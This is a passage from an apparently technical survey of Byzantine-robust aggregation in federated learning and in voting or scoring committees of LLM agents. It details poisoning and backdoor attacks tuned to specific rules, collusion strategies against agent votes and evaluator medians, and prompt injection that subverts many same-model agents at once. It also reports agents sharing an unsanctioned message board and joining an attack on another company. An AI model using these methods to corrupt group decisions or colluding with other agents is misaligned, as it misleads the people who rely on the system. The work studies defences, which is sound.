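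The proof has a second condition, on the accuracy of the honest gradients. If $g$ is the true gradient, $d$ the number of entries and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each entry, it requires

$$\eta(n, f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert.$$

For ten clients and three colluders, $\eta$ is about 9.1, so the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, can be at most about a ninth of the true gradient's length. Clients can reduce this error by using more data in each round. But the true gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches its best state, so the condition eventually fails, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Fall of Empires*.

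Krum does poorly on the cost estimates from the previous section when the colluders stay within the range of honest answers. The seven honest agents answer between 96 and 104, with a mean of 100. If the three colluders all answer one million, Krum returns 99 or 101, which tie for the lowest score. If they all answer 104, Krum returns 104, while the median is 101.5.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, instead apply the trimmed mean or the median to each entry of the vectors separately. If a fraction $\alpha$ of $n$ clients collude and each client has $N$ data points, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

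$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}},$$

and the median adds a term of order $1/N$. More clients reduce only the second term. The error that colluders cause shrinks only if each client has more data.

This result assumes that the honest values in each entry are not too skewed. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that without this assumption, the error of both rules can grow with $\sqrt{d}$, while the best known rules avoid this factor. For vectors with 10,000 entries, the factor is 100.

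### Hiding a large lie in a long vector

Two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every entry or greatly in one. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, used this in an attack. If each entry of an honest gradient varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical honest gradient with $d$ entries is about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ from the honest average. A colluder can send the honest average with one entry changed by that distance. With 80,000 entries, the changed entry is off by about 283 standard deviations, but the vector is as close to the honest average as a typical honest gradient.

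Colluders who all send the same vector can go further, because they are at distance zero from one another. Suppose seven honest vectors lie at a distance $r$ from their average and are equally far from one another, as random vectors in many dimensions roughly are. Three colluders send one vector at a distance $D$ from that average, at right angles to the honest deviations. Krum scores each vector on its five nearest neighbours. A colluder has two neighbours at distance zero and three honest ones, so its score is $3(r^2 + D^2)$. An honest vector with five honest neighbours scores $5 \times \frac{7}{3}r^2$. Krum therefore returns the colluders' vector for any $D$ up to about $1.7r$. The geometric median equals their vector only for $D$ up to $0.47r$.

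El Mhamdi and colleagues tested their attack on digit recognition, with 27 colluders among 57 clients, the most that Krum allows. They stopped the attack after 50 rounds, and every client was honest after that. Under Krum, the model was still useless 950 rounds later because the attack had pushed its parameters into a region that ordinary training could not leave.

Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a second stage. The server runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen vector to a shortlist, until the shortlist holds $n - 2f$ vectors. Then, for each entry, it averages the $n - 4f$ shortlisted values closest to their median. A vector with one extreme entry may reach the shortlist, but the second stage discards that entry. With 9 colluders among 39 clients, the same attack didn't affect Bulyan.

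Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f + 3$ clients to tolerate $f$ colluders, so it can tolerate only one in a group of ten. It also slows training when nobody is attacking, especially if each client uses little data per round.

### Small lies in every entry

Bulyan stops a large lie in one entry. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, spread small lies over all the entries. In each entry, the colluders send the same value, $\mu + z\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that they estimate from their own honest data. They choose $z$ so that enough honest clients lie even further out, which makes the colluders' value the median. With $b$ colluders, they need

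$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - b$$

honest clients beyond them, and they take the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z) < (n - s)/n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$ standard deviations.

For three colluders in ten, $s$ is 3 and $\Phi(z)$ must stay below 0.7, so $z$ is 0.52. For four, $s$ is 2, the limit is 0.8 and $z$ is 0.84.

These shifts are somewhat too large for small groups, because the formula divides by all $n$ clients although only the $n - b$ honest ones can lie beyond the colluders. At $z = 0.52$, each of seven honest clients has a 30% chance of lying beyond the colluders, and three or more do in only 35% of rounds. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) suggested using $(n - b - s)/(n - b)$ instead. This gives shifts of 0.18 for three colluders and 0.43 for four, and both succeed in about 65% of rounds.

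Even shifts this small can do harm, because they affect every parameter in every round. Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With no defence in place, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% when all clients shifted by half a standard deviation.

In a further test, a fifth of 51 clients colluded and shifted their values by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% of its normal value under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. The shift exceeded the formula's limit, which is only about 0.5 standard deviations for ten colluders among 51. The ranking still fits the cost estimates, in which the mean was the least sensitive to moderate lies. Averaging dilutes the colluders' values with the honest ones, while Krum may adopt one colluder's entire vector.

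The same method can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. In one test, 12 of 51 clients tried to make the model put any photograph with a bright square in its corner into one class. This worked on 81% of such photographs under the trimmed mean and 7% under plain averaging. Under the trimmed mean, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 59.6% to 55.6%.

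The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that a targeted attack on training may need fewer colluders than an untargeted one, because it changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. In a group of agents that answers one question, however, forcing a chosen answer is harder than forcing any wrong answer.

### Results that are close but point the wrong way

The proofs for robust rules bound the distance between the combined gradient and the true one. Xie and colleagues observe that training also depends on the combined gradient's direction. If its inner product with the true gradient is negative, meaning the two point in broadly opposite directions, the update makes the model worse. Near the end of training, the true gradient is so short that even a small error can turn the combined gradient against it.

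In the inner-product manipulation attack, the colluders send the honest average multiplied by $-\epsilon$. A large $\epsilon$ works best against the median because it puts all the colluders' values on one side of the honest ones. For example, if the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two colluders send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, while the honest mean is 0.1.

Against Krum, a small $\epsilon$ works best because the colluders must stay close to honest vectors. If six honest values are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 and three colluders all send −0.1, Krum returns −0.1, which is outside the range of the honest values. The median always stays within that range as long as the colluders are a minority.

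The attack stopped both the median and Krum from training a useful image classifier when the 25 clients included the most colluders each rule permits, 12 for the median and 11 for Krum. Earlier tests of Krum also reversed the gradient, but made it so long that Krum easily rejected it. In the original tests of the median, the colluders had mislabelled data, and their gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest ones and partly cancelled out.

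### Fitting the attack to the rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, used 20 colluders among 100 clients, far below Krum's threshold of 48. They also told the server the exact number of colluders, which a real server would not know, so its settings were always right.

The attacker first works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then pushes it the other way. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the colluders send values just beyond the most extreme honest value in that direction. Against Krum, one colluder sends a vector that points the wrong way and is as long as it can be while Krum still selects it. The other colluders send nearly identical vectors to support it.

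The table shows the share of handwritten digits that the resulting neural network misread. In the "random values" column, the colluders sent noise with the same mean and spread as honest updates.

| Rule | No attack | Random values | Attacker sees only the colluders' data | Attacker sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

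Uncoordinated noise had almost no effect, so the damage came from how the colluders chose their values. On a harder set of clothing pictures, Krum's error rose from 16% to 91%. Random guessing among ten classes gives 90% error, so Krum broke down by the standard that He proposed for classifiers. The trimmed mean and the median kept error below 30% on the same pictures.

None of this contradicts the proofs. Fang and colleagues point out that error rates such as the one for the trimmed mean leave out constant factors, so a rate multiplied by 100 counts as the same rate.

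*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) generalized the approach. The attacker estimates the average of the honest updates, chooses a harmful direction and moves as far in that direction as the aggregation rule allows. An attacker who doesn't know the rule stays close to the honest updates, assuming that any robust rule accepts vectors there.

In one test on CIFAR-10, where the attacker couldn't see the honest updates, the attack by Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy by 11.8% and the one by Baruch and colleagues by 30.0%. The new attack reduced it by 45.6% when the attacker knew the rule and by 44.5% when the attacker didn't, so keeping the rule secret gave almost no protection.

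Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also propose a defence that finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates furthest along it. On CIFAR-10, it cut the largest loss of accuracy from 36.8% to 6.1%, even against an attack designed for it. It was less reliable when the clients had different kinds of data and the attacker could see their updates.

### Small biases over many rounds

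A small shift becomes serious when the colluders repeat it in the same direction, because a constant bias does not cancel over many rounds as random errors partly do.

Even in a model with one parameter, a bias that is hard to notice among individual gradients can make the final error much larger than usual. Suppose that in each round, seven honest clients measure the parameter's distance from its best value, each with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the server corrects a tenth of the average distance they report. Without an attack, the parameter settles around the best value with a standard deviation of about $0.09\sigma$. If colluders shift each round's average by $0.5\sigma$, the parameter settles about $0.5\sigma$ away from the best value, which is almost six times the usual error. The drift stops there because the honest clients' corrections cancel the colluders' shift,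 but a neural network may move to a region from which it doesn't return.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that when an aggregation rule looks at each round separately, attackers can coordinate over time to prevent the model from reaching a good state, even if the rule limits their influence in every round.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a defence with two parts. With worker momentum, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. If each new gradient has a weight of one tenth and the true gradient changes slowly, the spread among honest clients falls to about $0.23\sigma$. Three colluders in ten who shift by 0.52 times the spread can then move the result by only $0.12\sigma$. With centred clipping, the server starts from the previous round's result and limits each client's deviation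 from it to a length of at most $\tau$ before averaging. Three colluders in ten can then contribute at most $0.3\tau$. In their tests, the combination consistently outperformed the earlier rules.

### The contest since then

Researchers have also defeated newer rules that clip or filter updates, using attacks designed for those rules. They are still proposing both attacks and defences. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack in which the compromised clients don't need to collude, and *EnCAgg* (2026) proposes a defence that groups updates into clusters.

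Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring vectors instead of returning one, often works better than Krum in practice, but it had no proof until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) supplied one. The paper's bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) proves that the distance between Krum's result and the geometric median of the honest vectors can be arbitrarily many times larger than the error that no rule could avoid.

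*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) examined how much these attacks matter for real federated systems and concluded that such systems are quite robust in practice, even with simple defences. A network of phones may have millions of clients, so an attacker would need hundreds of thousands of them to control a fifth. This reassurance doesn't extend to a group of ten agents, where an attacker would need only two.

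### What carries over to agents

A colluder can hide a lie more easily when answers have more dimensions. A single number has no other entries in which a colluder can appear normal, so a manager that takes the median of cost estimates doesn't face the attack that Bulyan was built to stop. Embeddings are vulnerable because they represent written answers as vectors with many entries. With 1,000 entries, a vector can be off by about 32 standard deviations in one direction and still be no further from the honest average than an ordinary answer. Ten answers are also far too few to learn how much honest answers normally vary in each direction. But the attacker has to find a text with the desired embedding, whereas a client in federated learning can send any vector.

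Bias accumulates only if later work builds on earlier results. If a group answers a single question, colluders can shift the result once. In a chain of subtasks, the manager may pass each result on as the starting point for the next. Suppose ten groups revise a cost estimate in turn, and three colluders in each raise the median by 1.5%, as in the earlier example. The final estimate is then 16% too high, although no single step looks suspicious. If only one group has colluders, the shift happens once, although later agents may still rely on the shifted result. Chains of subtasks are also much shorter than training runs. Fang and colleagues trained their neural networks for 2,000 rounds, while each of the systems that Wang and colleagues attacked had four groups.

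Agents in a chain may be less able to recover, however. In training, honest clients measure the error again in every round and correct the model. Agents that receive an earlier result as fact will not correct it unless someone asks them to check it against the original task. The remedy of Karimireddy and colleagues is also hard to copy, because successive subtasks usually involve different questions, and averaging an agent's answers to different questions makes no sense.

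Disagreement among honest participants helps the attacker in both settings. According to the conference abstract of *A Little Is Enough*, high variance among the clients makes the attack possible. When all clients shifted by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on handwritten digits, but from 59.6% to 20.9% on the harder photographs, where honest gradients differ more. If the honest cost estimates were spread ten times as widely, three colluders could move the median by 15 instead of 1.5. A group of agents is therefore easiest to mislead on questions its honest members find difficult.

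A designer can reduce this disagreement by asking each agent the same question several times and averaging its answers, much as clients reduce their error by using more data. Averaging reduces the random variation within each agent but not the differences between models.

A federated learning server can also defend against attacks by testing each update on data with known answers and rejecting those that make the model worse. Fang and colleagues found that this worked well against their attack on the trimmed mean, but not against their attack on Krum. A manager usually asks agents a question because it doesn't know the answer, so it can't test their replies this way.

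A colluder can't tell a small lie on a multiple-choice question, because it has to support a wrong option. Disagreement among the honest agents still helps the colluders, because it splits votes that would otherwise go to the right option.

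## How many colluders can a vote withstand when honest agents are sometimes wrong?

When a question has a fixed set of answers, a manager can decide by plurality, so the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. If every honest agent is right, the colluders must match the honest agents in number to force a tie and have one more to win. Honest mistakes lower the number of colluders needed, especially when the mistaken agents vote for the option that the colluders support.

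### The breakdown fraction

Suppose that each honest agent gives the right answer with probability $p$ and the most popular wrong answer with probability $q$. A fraction $\varepsilon = b/n$ of the agents collude, and all of them vote for that popular wrong answer. In a large group, the right answer then gets a share of about $(1-\varepsilon)p$ of the votes, and the wrong one gets about $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon$. The two are level when $\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)(p-q)$, which gives the breakdown fraction

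$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{p-q}{1+p-q}.$$

With two options, every mistake goes to the same wrong answer, so $q = 1-p$ and the formula becomes $(2p-1)/(2p)$. With four options and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, $q = (1-p)/3$.

| Honest agents' accuracy p | Two options | Four options, mistakes spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 42% |
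| 0.7 | 29% | 37.5% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 32% |

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer usually needs more colluders. If honest agents choose that answer with probability $r$, $r$ replaces $q$ in the formula. With $p = 0.8$ and an answer that no honest agent would choose, the fraction is 44%, whatever the number of options.

Attackers who only want the group to be wrong need to know which mistake is popular. They can often find out by asking their own agents the question several times, much as Wang and colleagues' attacker used its own agents' answers in place of the honest agents' answers. On some questions the popular mistake is more common than the right answer. The formula then gives a negative number, and the group is wrong even without any colluders.

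### Ten voters

In a small group, the honest agents may by chance make more mistakes than usual, so colluders can win with less than the breakdown fraction. The table shows what happens with ten voters, two options and $p = 0.8$, assuming honest agents err independently.

| Colluders | Right answer wins | Tie | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 6% |
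| 3 | 58% | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 26% | 39% | 34% |
| 5 | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The right answer needs six of the ten votes to win outright. With three colluders, at least six of the seven honest agents have to be right, which happens with probability $0.8^7 + 7 \times 0.8^6 \times 0.2 \approx 0.58$. This group fails to return the right answer on about 42% of questions, even though its share of colluders, 30%, is well below the large-group limit of 37.5%. With 30 colluders among 100 voters, the right answer would win about 95% of the time.

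Most of the failures with three colluders are ties, so the manager's rule for ties matters. If the manager picks one of the tied options at random, the group is right 71% of the time. If the manager declines to answer, the colluders keep the group from answering more than a quarter of questions. Adding one honest agent prevents ties on questions with two options, because there are then eleven voters, and the group is right 80% of the time with the same three colluders.

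When the success level $s$ is one half, the breakdown point of this group is 0.4 if the attacker succeeds whenever the group fails to return the right answer, and 0.5 if the attacker succeeds only when the wrong answer wins outright.

### Different models make the same mistakes

The table assumes independent errors, but language models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong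 answers, and so did accurate models from different developers.

This concentration of mistakes lowers the breakdown fraction only slightly. If one wrong option attracts 75% of the mistakes and two others share the rest, two wrong agents pick the same option about 60% of the time. At $p = 0.8$, $q$ is then 0.15 and the breakdown fraction falls from 42% to 39%.

It matters more that models tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. The majority was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% for independent voters with the same error rates. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The reference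 answers were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

For the nine models, $\bar\rho$ was 0.39 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ was 2.2. Adding models with the same correlation could never raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much evidence the votes contain, but the manager still counts all nine, so it doesn't follow that two or three colluders could outvote nine agents.

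More capable models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between frontier models and smaller open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding five of the smaller models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies, voting without the others, reached 93.3%.

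Running one model several times barely improves a vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept a claim, a solution or a piece of code. They treat each vote as the result of a hidden score and estimate how closely two agents' scores correlate. The median correlation between two runs of the same model was 1.00, and a majority of three runs was barely better than one run. The average correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6.

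A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Shared errors give colluders free votes

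Suppose that honest agents are always right on half of all questions and right 60% of the time on the other, harder half, where there are two options. Their average accuracy is 0.8, and the formula then gives a breakdown fraction of 37.5%. But on the hard questions the breakdown fraction is only 17%. If 20% of a large group collude, 32% of the votes on each hard question are honest mistakes and 20% come from colluders, so the wrong answer wins with 52%. The group is therefore wrong on half of all questions, even though the share of colluders is well below the 37.5% calculated from average accuracy.

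Li and Hai's model allows the same calculation when difficulty varies more smoothly. Part of each agent's hidden score is common to all agents, and $\rho$ is the resulting correlation between the scores of two agents. With two options, the right answer wins only if the share of honest agents who choose it is above $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$. In a very large group, the wrong answer therefore wins with probability

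$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\big) - \Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given value. Without colluders, this reduces to Li and Hai's own formula for the error that remains however many agents vote. The table uses $p = 0.8$.

| Colluding fraction | Wrong answer wins, independent errors | Wrong answer wins, ρ = 0.6 |
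|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 10% | 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 27% |
| 40% | 100% | 38% |

When honest agents share errors, there is no longer a sharp threshold. Each additional colluder changes the outcome of a few more questions, starting with those on which the honest agents are almost evenly split. Colluders too few to win most questions can still decide the hard ones.

When colluders make up more than 37.5% of the group, shared errors help the group, because nearly all the honest agents are right together on easy questions. In the extreme case, all honest agents in a group of ten vote identically and are right 80% of the time. The group is then right on 80% of questions with anywhere from zero to four colluders. With independent errors, its accuracy would fall from 97% with no colluders to 26% with four. Shared errors therefore do the most harm when there are few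 colluders, and when there are none, ten agents that vote identically are no more accurate than one.

The figure of 0.6 is an average, and Li and Hai's estimates of $\rho$ vary widely across pairs of open-weight models from different families. Over that range, a majority vote among very many agents could retain anywhere from 21% to 90% of a single agent's error at $p = 0.8$.

### One message can subvert several agents

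An attacker can sometimes gain several colluders at once. Agents working on the same question often read the same documents, and an attacker may be able to hide instructions in one of them (prompt injection). If all the agents run the same model, a message that subverts one may subvert them all. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of failure monoculture collapse and notes that the resulting agreement can look like reliable consensus.

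Reliability engineers describe such failures with a beta-factor model, which attributes part of each component's failure probability to a cause that makes all components fail at once. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to ordinary errors in a vote among three language models, but it also fits attacks. Suppose a message subverts each of ten agents with probability 10%. If the agents fail independently, the message subverts five or more of them 0.16% of the time. If half of each agent's risk comes from a common cause, the message subverts all ten together 5% of the time, about 30 times as often.

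The manager that counts the votes is another common cause. Tunctürk and colleagues put the system's failure probability at $\theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\Phi_k$, where $\theta_V$ is the probability that the manager fails and $\Phi_k$ is the probability that the agents' vote fails. Adding agents can reduce only $\Phi_k$, and an attacker who subverts the manager needs no colluders.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on another company. This suggests that agents with the same origin can fail together.

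Using several models limits the damage if an attack on one doesn't work on the others. Suppose ten agents run on five models, two per model, and the attacker can subvert one model. That gives two colluders, and at $p = 0.8$ with independent errors the group is right 80% of the time. If four agents instead run on the same model and the attacker subverts that one, the group is right only 26% of the time.

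How well attacks transfer between models depends on the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings of text that an algorithm optimised against one small Qwen model. They worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attacks written by people transferred much better. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on the strongest ones. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated these figures.

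*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different attacks it takes to compromise every model in a pool. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after the models received further training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after more training on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied pool of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 1.7 over the same two steps. The paper tested attacks that make models comply with harmful requests, not attacks that change their votes, but the results suggest that models with different names can acquire the same weaknesses from training on the same model's outputs.

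*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that committees of models with different architectures resisted injected messages significantly better than committees whose models shared one architecture. Four kinds of attack succeeded 15% to 27% of the time against mixed committees of five models and 10% to 19% of the time against mixed committees of seven.

A manager can also give each family of models one vote, however many agents it has. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that this can improve accuracy when one family is much larger than the others and every family is right more often than not. This rule also prevents an attacker from winning by subverting one large family. But it gives small families more weight, so it would help an attacker who can add a few agents that run, or claim to run, unusual models.

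### Are 2f + 1 agents enough?

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose a system that splits a task into small steps, gives each step to several agents and takes the most common answer. They claim that $2f+1$ agents are enough to tolerate $f$ faults, while Byzantine protocols need $3f+1$. They argue that models' errors can be treated as crash faults because models don't try to defeat the vote. In distributed computing, however, a crash fault means that a computer stops sending messages. An agent that makes a mistake still sends an answer, and its vote counts against the right answer.

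The number $2f+1$ is still correct when a trusted manager counts the votes, because $f+1$ right answers always outnumber $f$ wrong ones, even if the $f$ agents collude. The argument about crash faults is therefore unnecessary. The $3f+1$ requirement comes from settings without a trusted manager.

$f$ has to cover every agent that is wrong, whether through error or malice. Lee and colleagues also count both kinds together, because the other agents cannot tell them apart. To withstand $b$ colluders and $e$ honest mistakes on the same question, a vote needs $2(b+e)+1$ agents, so five agents can tolerate two wrong answers. If each honest agent errs independently 5% of the time, three or more of five honest agents are wrong on 0.12% of questions. If one of the five is a colluder, this rises to 1.4%. With two colluders, it rises to 14%, because all three honest agents then have to be right.

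Patel and colleagues also assume that agents err independently and seldom choose the same wrong answer. Colluders violate both assumptions by design, and evidence from Kim and colleagues and from Kohli shows that honest models often violate them too. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all agents share.

Its main result is that 13 agents with a 5% error rate produce 3.4 errors per million steps. An appendix states that the error rates follow from the binomial formula, which assumes independence and actually gives about 1.0 per million for 13 agents. But the paper also reports a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Its own formula for correlated errors is

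$$P = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p_{\text{err}},$$

where $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate of the vote under independence and $p_{\text{err}}$ is that of a single agent. With $\rho = 0.08$ and $p_{\text{err}} = 0.05$, this comes to about 4,000 errors per million. The paper claims that the system could reach its target even with a correlation of about 0.99. Solving the formula for 3.4 errors per million gives a maximum of about 0.00005 with 13 agents, and with the 11 agents in the paper's example even independent errors would miss the target.

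The reported votes also look more divided than independent votes would be. If five agents each err independently 5% of the time, two or more are wrong on 2.3% of steps, but Patel and colleagues report contested votes, such as three against two, on about 11%. Either the agents were wrong more often than 5% of the time, or the system sometimes counted equivalent answers as different.

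## What does a robust average of evaluators' scores protect?

Free text has no average or median, and votes work poorly on it because ten correct legal summaries will rarely match word for word, so each would get a single vote. Instead, the group can use evaluators, which are agents that score other agents' answers. A robust rule combines the scores for each answer, and the group returns the answer with the highest combined score.

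The guarantees for robust averages apply again when the averaged values are evaluators' scores, but they cover only the scores. A robust average limits the effect of colluding evaluators who lie about the answers they read. It does not stop colluding workers, the agents that write the answers, from trying to mislead honest evaluators.

### How DecentLLMs chooses an answer

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes a system called DecentLLMs, which handles a question in four steps:

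1. Each worker writes an answer without seeing the other workers' answers.
2. Each evaluator reads all the answers and gives each one five scores from 0 to 20. The scores measure whether the answer contradicts known facts, invents facts, ignores the instructions, strays from the context of the question or contains faulty logic. Higher scores are better.
3. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' score vectors, which have five entries each.
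4. It turns the result into a single score out of 100, apparently by adding the five entries, and returns the answer with the highest score.

Jo designed the system for networks without a trusted manager, so every evaluator carries out the last two steps itself. A manager could do the same calculation.

Jo prefers the geometric median to Krum and Bulyan because it tolerates more Byzantine inputs. It takes longer to compute, but this hardly matters when each vector has five entries. The system chose a correct answer for 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

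### Seven lying evaluators out of fifteen

Jo tested how many Byzantine evaluators the system can tolerate on a single MMLU-Pro question. Nine honest workers ran small open-weight models, and five of them answered correctly. A tenth worker was Byzantine. The eight honest evaluators ran stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Jo then added Byzantine evaluators, which gave full marks to the Byzantine worker's answer and zero to every other answer.

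A correct answer won with up to six Byzantine evaluators. With seven, or 47% of the fifteen evaluators, the Byzantine worker's answer won. Jo calls six the theoretical limit, but the paper's own formula for the geometric median, $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$, gives seven for fifteen evaluators. The median itself breaks only when an eighth Byzantine evaluator joins the eight honest ones.

The system failed one step earlier because it uses the scores to rank answers. A bounded shift can reverse the ranking of two answers if it is larger than the gap between their scores. Colluders can also close the gap by raising one answer's score and lowering the other's.

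Jo's paper gives each evaluator's total score for each answer, so we can calculate what would have happened with an ordinary median of the totals.

| Lying evaluators | Best correct answer | Byzantine worker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 90 | 28 |
| 3 of 11 | 83 | 35 |
| 6 of 14 | 74 | 38.5 |
| 7 of 15 | 66 | 39 |
| 8 of 16 | 33 | 69.5 |

If the rule had simply taken the ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores, a correct answer would still have won against seven lying evaluators. That median always stays within the range of the honest totals as long as most evaluators are honest. The geometric median of five separate scores can produce a total outside that range.

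For example, suppose that five honest evaluators each give an answer zero on a different one of five criteria and full marks on the other four, so that all five totals are 80. Four colluders then give the answer zero on everything. The median of the nine totals is still 80, but the geometric median is about 5.3 on each criterion, for a total of 27. It is this low because the colluders all pull it towards zero, while the honest evaluators pull in different directions and partly cancel one another out. Real evaluators will seldom disagree this sharply, but milder disagreement may explain why Jo's system failed at seven.

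Scoring each criterion separately does have an advantage, because a rule can then consider the scores together. Acharya and colleagues point out that only such a rule can detect when an evaluator's scores look normal on each criterion but form an implausible combination. When they corrupted judges' scores in this way, the geometric median did about 19% better than a plain average.

### A wrong answer that nearly wins

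The Byzantine worker's answer in Jo's test was easy to recognise. Jo simulated Byzantine workers by inserting advertisements into ordinary answers and changing numbers at random. The honest evaluators scored the altered answer between 0 and 39 out of 100, and Jo acknowledges that it contained "clear signs of malicious content".

If the attacker only wants the group to be wrong, the colluding evaluators can support a wrong answer that has a better chance of winning. One honest worker's wrong answer scored 83.0, close to the winner's 88.2, and three of the eight honest evaluators gave it 95 points or more.

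With an ordinary median of the totals and no colluders, this wrong answer gets 83.5 and the best correct answer gets 90. If one lying evaluator gives the wrong answer 100 and every other answer zero, the wrong answer wins 85 to 84. With two such evaluators, it wins 90 to 83.5. One colluder among nine evaluators can make the group wrong on this question, although it takes eight colluders among sixteen evaluators to make the group choose the answer with the advertisements.

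We can estimate how large a gap colluders can close in a large group of evaluators. Suppose that honest scores for each answer follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the evaluators collude, they can lower the median score of the leading answer and raise that of its rival by equal amounts. The ranking reverses if the gap between the two honest medians is smaller than

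$$2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

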